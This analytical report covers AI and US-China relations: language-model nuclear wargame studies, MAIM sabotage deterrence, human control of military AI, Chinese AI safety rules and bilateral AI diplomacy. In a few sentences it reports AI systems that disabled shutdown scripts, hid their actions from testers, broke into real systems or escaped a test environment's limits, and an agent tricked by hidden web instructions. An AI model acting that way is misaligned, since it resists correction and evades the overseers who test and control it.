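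GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played a leader in games without a deadline, and in all eight times it played one in games with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Threats did little to calm the other side, which de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

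The rules of Payne's game probably explain some of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won. Full nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. A real country that did so would expect its victim to fire back.

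In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, got much calmer results than Payne's games when they let models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. They gave two nuclear powers a border dispute, and the models avoided war even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes came only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and they cannot tell whether the freedom to set aims or the freedom to describe moves explains the difference. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, instead attribute escalation to training texts that contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario could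 help settle the question.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment, used separate questions instead of a game and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight American and Chinese models. In the crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but the models threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, made the most nuclear threats, while another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose nuclear options least often, so a model's country of origin does little to predict the advice it will give.

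GPT-5.2 took part in both this experiment and Payne's, with very different results. They differ partly because each of Payne's games involves many decisions. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would use them in roughly 28 percent of games. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's design, which includes deadlines, a reward for escalation and an opponent that retaliates.

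Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models' choices also varied by the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference need not be an error, since countries have different nuclear policies.

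Details that clearly should not matter, such as language, can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models play the same one-sided nuclear game in different languages. They found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Testing models only with the direct question would therefore miss what they do in a simulation.

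None of these experiments measures the probability of a war. Panda and Reddie point out that wargames traditionally produce data about human players, who bring their own professional habits and tolerance for risk. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions. The models also behaved much the same whether they were simulating pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", so they are poor stand-ins for a particular leader. None of the results can be checked against a real nuclear war between states, because there has never been one.

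The experiments are more useful as tests of advisory software. They show that the advice a defence ministry gets from such a system could change with the language of the question, or if an officer asked again, but they do not measure how often the officer would follow the advice.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

A country might also start a conflict over AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that major powers will sabotage or attack a rival's project before it produces superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

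Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. China could be destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of it, and would be at their mercy if they kept control. Either way, China would have a strong reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should bother to start such a project. If one starts a crash programme anyway, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to end in extreme escalation.

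MAIM can deter only if governments can detect a dangerous project in time. Satellites can show them large data centres, but not a better training method or a model that a company keeps in-house. AI Frontiers notes that AI capabilities are much harder to estimate than numbers of ships or warheads. A government that relied on poor intelligence might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

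China must also be able to do enough damage to cause a long delay. A cyberattack might ruin a training run, and missiles could destroy a data centre, but a copy of the model's weights might survive elsewhere. American AI companies have many data centres, so China would probably have to hit several at once.

The attack must then stay limited, which requires the country under attack to accept the loss of a very expensive project without starting a war. Both sides also need roughly the same idea of which projects justify sabotage. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest here, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a government threatens to strike first, at a point in a research project that nobody can identify with confidence.

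*Against racing to AGI* accepts that this kind of deterrence would slow both sides and so avoid a race, but objects that the threat itself risks military escalation. If developers protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer work, only the threat of missile attack is left, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. If that is right, better security at AI laboratories would protect models from theft but also remove the mildest ways for a rival to stop a project.

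Supporters of MAIM could reply that states will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the idea as policy, so it is better to discuss the limits beforehand. This is fair, but a motive for sabotage does not make a standoff stable. MAIM is more convincing as a warning against a crash programme than as a way to keep the peace.

### What "human involvement" can mean

Governments often respond to these dangers by promising to keep people in charge. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in 2024, and Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on major military decisions in Shenzhen in November 2026. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that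 neither side has explained how that will work. A person can be involved at several points, and has much more control at some than at others.

A warship might use AI to defend itself against drones. Under the strictest arrangement, the system finds a target and waits for an officer to approve each shot. The officer can catch a mistake, but only with enough time and information to question the system's output. If 20 drones arrive within 90 seconds, the officer has less than five seconds for each decision. Large-scale attacks create the same problem. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war. A single officer approving them all would have had to make a decision about every four minutes, day and night. Many officers can share the work, but each may still approve strikes with little scrutiny.

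A supervised system fires by itself unless the officer stops it. This is fast enough to respond to 20 drones, and the officer can watch for a general fault instead of checking every target. But if the system mistakes a passenger aircraft for a drone, the officer has to notice before it fires, and an officer who has watched it work correctly for months may not be looking closely.

A commander can also set the rules beforehand and leave the system to follow them. The rules might limit its targets to small drones within five kilometres of the ship for the next two hours. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact may have to work this way. The commander then has to anticipate the situations it could meet. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire after an hour, the news may not reach the vehicle.

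Requiring a person to approve each strike does not always ensure the most careful control. A commander who allows a system to shoot at drones for ten minutes over empty sea may have more real control than an officer who approves hundreds of targets picked by software. How much control a person has depends on how much time they have, what they can see and whether they can realistically say no.

Even a president who personally orders a nuclear launch may have had only six minutes to decide and a false warning from software. A rule about who orders a launch would not give the president more time or make submarines harder to find. If the Shenzhen understanding covers only major decisions, it may not cover a drone that fires on a patrol boat, even though that could start a much larger fight.

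## How does China see advanced AI and its risks?

Chinese leaders promise to keep people in control of civilian AI as well as of weapons. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. An official might want to stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, or a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party. Judging which matters more requires comparing speeches with the rules companies must follow, the testing companies do and the projects the state pays for.

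### What Chinese leaders say

In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with one of his most significant public statements on AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also wanted officials to keep improving their measures against loss of control.

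DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects specialists' comments on Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. But she is not sure that Chinese leaders share the worry, common among Western safety researchers, that a very capable model could pursue aims its developers never intended. The Chinese term for "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

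Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety only briefly, near the end of a speech. She thinks they took little interest in the safety of the underlying models while China's were far behind. Now that the gap has narrowed, China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead on AI governance. She leaves open whether China will act on what its leaders say.

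Concern about losing control of AI has not led Chinese officials to favour slower development. In September 2026, after American AI executives called for a slowdown, a state newspaper described their calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" on September 14. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called the next day for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control.

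These two positions are compatible if the risk is real but manageable, which is how CNA describes the usual view among Chinese policymakers. Some Chinese experts also think the worst dangers are far off. Before Xi's speech, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. (Concordia AI is a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.)

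Xi also urged countries to encourage open source. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees two pressures against openness: larger models cost more to train, which gives companies more reason to charge for them, and stronger models do more harm when misused. But free Chinese models can also make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and she reads the speech as a sign that Xi is not ready to give up that advantage. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* judged that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight releases.

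### What the state requires

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register and test their models, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. Officials designed the early rules to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of online information.

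Under a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI, a developer compiles a bank of test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and its model must answer at least 90 percent of them acceptably. The questions must cover risks ranging from threats to the socialist system to discrimination and false advertising. A chatbot that gave an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would do badly on the political questions, even if it were safe in other ways.

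Regulators have since used the same tools for other purposes. Sheehan lists labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots (which act as a user's friend or partner), and emerging safeguards for agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the last two. The ban on AI partners for minors responds to a worry that many Western parents would share, and has little to do with censorship in the usual sense.

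AI agents became a public issue in early 2026, when the agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions on a web page could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", guidance whose title drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

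In May three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Users should also keep the final decision. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, expects to be the world's first.

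The most explicit Chinese warnings about losing control of AI come from a series of safety frameworks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes them under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The first two editions described future dangers, according to a report in The Straits Times, while the third also covers events that have already happened.

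| Edition | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their actions from testers and broken into real systems |

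TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also points to signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control where that leads. It includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Like AISI, TC260 warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models.

The same document shows how broadly Chinese officials understand safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260's list of risks includes illegal model outputs and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. TC260 also makes AI innovation its first priority. So an American negotiator who agrees with a Chinese counterpart that AI must be "safe" might be agreeing to much less than it seems.

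The frameworks are non-binding guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes version 2.0 as a useful sign of what Chinese experts think and of the standards or regulations that may follow. Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. The same model could therefore rank low in a shopping app and much higher in the control room of a power station.

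China has been slower to pass binding law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator did not hurry to add binding rules after those it passed on generative AI, and relied on the yearly frameworks instead. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Lu writes that, for now, China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that applications run on.

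The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments and scrutiny after release. China therefore has stronger legal power over its companies, but has so far used it mostly for purposes other than preventing catastrophic risks. A regulator that can block a chatbot for its political answers could also block one that helps a user make a virus. It would need good tests and the will to delay a valuable product.

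China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that the Party's political goals severely constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the Chinese idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. These are good reasons not to copy the system, but weaker reasons to ignore the warnings about agents, which would apply just as well in a democracy.

### What Chinese developers do

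Several Chinese developers have signed safety commitments organised by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that they renewed the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek did not take part in the second round. Some Chinese companies had also signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which require each company to publish a plan for managing severe risks. None of them had fulfilled those commitments by then, and compliance among the other signatories was uneven.

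The second round took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the association describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British institute, it is a loose coalition that includes universities and state think tanks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) points out that the association's closeness to the state gives its members more influence at home but makes them harder for foreign researchers to trust. A foreign co-author may not know whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal judgment or a government message.

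Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that at the conference's first plenary on AI safety, in 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a plan for reducing frontier AI risks, along with results from the lab's own tests.

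Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an assessment scheme that companies are invited to register for. Because registration is voluntary, the results are likely to cover mainly companies that expect to do well. Concordia AI also reports that in separate tests by a state-affiliated think tank, most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

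Concordia AI also runs a platform for monitoring frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices can rise even if developers have not become more careless, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same safeguards.

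Some companies seem to be taking more care. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September and October 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before everyone can download the weights, but it helps much less once they can, as the Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 show.

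Research on frontier safety is younger in China than in the United States, according to Sheehan, though it has grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject over the previous six months, and 11 research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The number of papers is weak evidence of whether a company would delay a launch over a paper's findings.

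American developers generally do more frontier testing than Chinese ones, and Anthropic has proposed that independent monitors work inside AI companies. China has no such proposal and relies on developers' legal duties, state standards and outside testing. But neither country's developers can reliably contain their strongest agents. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that American testing does not keep American models under control, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment in August 2026.

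Comparing reported incidents at American and Chinese companies would be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of agents that broke into other organisations' systems, whereas British testers discovered the problem with Kimi K3. If Chinese companies disclose fewer failures, that may be because they have fewer, test less, or don't report what they find.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

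American politicians often describe China as a rival in a race to superintelligence. Many China specialists reply that the Chinese government cares more about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Both sides have good evidence, partly because the politicians are usually talking about Chinese companies and the specialists about the government.

The best evidence for a race is the stated goals of Chinese founders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Founders have reason to exaggerate their ambitions to recruit staff and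 attract investors, but American founders have the same incentives and few people dismiss their ambitions.

The government's own plans support the view that China is focused on industrial adoption. Its main policy, "AI Plus", promotes AI across the economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models well short of AGI. In his Shanghai speech, Xi valued China's core AI industries at no less than one trillion yuan and mentioned household devices and manufacturing, but not AGI.

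Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In his account, the United States concentrates money and chips on a few companies that build ever more capable models, while the Chinese state builds computing networks, opens up places to use AI and coordinates government departments so that AI spreads through the economy. China issued a plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026.

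But Lu Chuanying presents this as a different route to AGI, not a decision to do without it. He argues that China, as part of its industrial policy, is building the abilities that AGI would need. The computing networks that serve factories could also help train a frontier model. A government could therefore put adoption first today and still be well prepared to shift its focus to AGI later.

Company behaviour is also ambiguous. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Sixth Tone found many Chinese companies more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models. That fits both a national preference for adoption and a shortage of chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese industry as building around that shortage. A developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute has to care about efficiency, however ambitious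 its founder is. Only a large increase in chip supply would show whether Chinese companies preferred cheap models or had no choice.

The evidence suggests that Chinese government policy focuses on adopting AI, while some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI. No public Chinese programme resembles the Manhattan Project for AGI that a US commission recommended in 2024. Still, the government does not stop companies from pursuing AGI, and their models are only months behind US ones. Widespread adoption is also risky. If agents run payroll, traffic lights and water pumps in hundreds of cities, a fault they share could do great damage even without superintelligence.

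Outsiders cannot see much of the evidence that would show how China views advanced AI and its risks. Until the Shanghai speech, Xi's most detailed remarks on AI came from closed Politburo study sessions, and the public saw only summaries. A secret military project would not appear in a policy paper. Registration applies to services offered to the public, so it reveals little about models that a company uses only in-house, such as for research on its next model. Foreigners also cannot easily tell whether a Chinese scientist who sees a danger is free to say so.

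## What AI diplomacy has included China so far?

China has signed several broad international statements on AI, but it does not belong to most of the groups in which the United States and its allies compare tests and write standards. Its agreements with the United States are few and short. In 2024 the two countries issued matching statements on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of a serious AI event. American officials also describe an understanding on military AI from a November 2026 meeting, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not include it.

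### Who belongs to which forum

The G7 and the OECD are groups of mostly rich democracies. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and APEC has 21 member economies around the Pacific. In the table, "signed" means a government endorsed a forum's main statement. Of these statements, only the Council of Europe convention, which is a treaty, is legally binding.

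| Forum | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit (2023) | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit (2024) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit (2025) | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Delhi summit (2026) | Sharing the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |
| G7 Hiroshima process (from 2023) | Code of conduct for developers | Outside | Member |
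| OECD AI principles (2019) | Trustworthy AI | Outside, but backed similar G20 principles | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Outside | Signed in 2024 |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Joint testing | Outside | Member |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (from 2025) | Shared evidence and regular talks | Supports both | Voted against the panel's membership |
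| US declaration on military AI (2023) | Responsible military use | Outside | Author |
| Military AI summits (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026) | Responsible military use | Signed in 2023 only | Signed in 2023 and 2024 |
| APEC AI initiative (2025) | AI and economic growth | Adopted | Adopted |
| BRICS statement on AI (2025) | AI governance centred on the UN | Signed | Outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed 2025) | A global AI body | Proposer | Outside |

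China's role was limited from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit, its vice-minister of science and technology joined a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models. Largely the same countries later formed the network of AI safety institutes. Chinese testers have no regular place in that network, where British and American testers compare results such as signs that a model is hiding its abilities.

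Since 2025 the United States has also stayed out of some forums that China supports. It did not sign the Paris summit declaration, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Trump's officials reject what they see as central control of AI by international bodies. China risks little by supporting these forums, because none of them can inspect a Chinese model or fine a Chinese company.

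The United States and China agree most easily when a text is general. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills, and each government co-sponsored the other's. Both also backed an AI initiative at the APEC summit in South Korea a year later. Bessent stood in for Trump, who had already left, according to *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* (Regan, 2025).

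Xi used the same summit to propose a global body to govern AI. His government had first suggested one in July 2025, called the World AI Cooperation Organization and likely to be based in Shanghai. In July 2026 the government added an action plan for international cooperation. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, access to computing power and open-source development among the plan's eight areas. Poorer countries might want China's help in these three areas, but none of them involves limiting dangerous models.

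At that month's World AI Conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks. That timing does not fit well with Chinese commentators' claim that the Trump administration sought AI talks after the conference because it feared that China was pulling ahead.

**Russia** took no part in the Bletchley Park summit and belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of safety institutes. It lost its membership of the Council of Europe in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. It belongs to BRICS and APEC, and has voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its absence from the other forums matters little for frontier models, few of which are Russian, but a great deal for nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia had about 1,710 operational warheads and the United States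 1,770, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The Gulf states have joined forums on both sides. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration. Saudi Arabia also adheres to the OECD principles, while the Emirates joined BRICS in 2024. Both want American chips for large data centres and do a lot of business with China, so they have little reason to choose a side.

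A few developing countries take part in many AI forums, but a large number take part in almost none. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and India hosted the 2026 summit. But a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The UN's global dialogue is open to all 118. China's offers of data and computing power are likely to appeal to developing countries, whatever they think of its views on safety.

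### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the two sides' separate accounts, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stall partly to who took part in the talks. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. For example, an agreement to share results from testing AI agents for deception may need an engineer to explain the tests and identify the useful results, and a diplomat to promise that a ministry will share them.

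Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Financial reports that an official Chinese summary included the point about nuclear weapons.

That statement appears to be the only bilateral limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing. It is narrow, because an AI system could still identify an incoming missile, estimate its target and list possible responses, as long as a person gave the order. The statement also did not lead to wider nuclear talks, which had briefly resumed a year earlier and then stalled.

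### From Beijing to the first talks under Trump

Official AI talks resumed only in the second year of Trump's new term. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and on May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

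The American fact sheet on the visit seems to cover AI much less. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* describes its contents, from 200 Boeing aircraft to beef, poultry and rare earths, but mentions no AI dialogue. Bessent did speak about one, and Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*, from a small news site, reports that he expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminals. His aim was much narrower than Guo's, because a protocol against criminals would not require either government to change what its own companies or armed forces do.

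In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relays that report and describes the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Also in July, MacCarthy and Schonander advised both sides to limit the talks to exchanging technical practices and to exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models.

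This advice became harder to follow once the talks were part of a trade negotiation. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came two years earlier. The dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, in the United States. Bessent, who leads US relations with China, worked out the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint.

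This arrangement helps because Bessent and He meet often and can take a problem straight to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva could not easily do. But trade negotiators are used to bargaining, so one side might offer a safety measure in return for lower tariffs or more chips. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might end too. Expertise is also a problem, because Bessent runs the Treasury, while the US government's AI testers work at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

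Trump went into the September summit without seeking new safety measures. He had told reporters that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a hoax, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. At the White House on September 24, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. He also proposed that they jointly guard against its misuse, which was close to what Bessent had wanted in May.

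### The Washington agreement in two versions

The two governments published separate lists of results. The American one, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out late on September 25. The Chinese one, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), followed the next day, with AI as the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two AI passages together, and they compare as follows:

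| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
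| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American and Chinese sentences on AI differ mainly in vocabulary, and are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together and then changed the name. The items on Iran, by contrast, differ in policy. In the American version, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. In the Chinese version, Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

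Terminology could still cause trouble. The American fact sheet includes an agreement by both countries to use the term "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The Chinese list has no such clause. Trump wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

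*$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated report on NDTV, gives a second version of that reply that goes further, saying the ministry "valued" the American term. In the statement in Mint, China attaches importance to the American position, a common diplomatic courtesy that does not amount to agreement. China has kept using "AI" in its own texts.

Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas researchers use it to mean vastly superhuman systems. As long as both governments know this, an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers counts as an incident under either text. The difference would cause trouble if they negotiated a limit on superintelligence, because a Chinese official could accept it as a rule about distant future systems while an American company might fear that it covered the chatbot it already sells.

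Neither text defines an incident or names the officials who will take part. Nor does Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, find it clear what each side would have to tell the other. (The ways such a channel could work belong with other voluntary measures.)

Below its eight items, the Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This agreement does not mention AI, but it might be the more useful of the two arrangements if a drone fired on a patrol boat, because the officers on the line would know which units were nearby.

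CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit between Trump and Xi brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks such results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

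### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. The meeting lasted about an hour and continued into an unplanned lunch.

In the Chinese account, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports nothing from him about military AI. The foreign ministry also recorded that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

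The American account comes from a CNBC interview a day later, in which Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne has his fuller remarks. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later gave a much narrower rule, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

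Under the broad rule, for example, a person would need some part in each decision to fire by a warship whose defences shoot down drones automatically. Under the narrow rule, the ship could keep firing automatically as long as a person had ordered the operation. Bessent did not say which rule the presidents had agreed on.

The evidence that China accepted either rule comes from Bessent's own statements. Rediff (2026) prints his remarks alongside Xinhua's account, and the two share only the general idea of human control. Xi's phrase could cover weapons, but it could apply equally to a civilian AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the White House had not yet published its own account as of November 20.

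Bessent's claim is plausible because China had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But Bessent is a finance minister, and he was describing a military commitment in a television appearance. No published text explains what the commitment requires.

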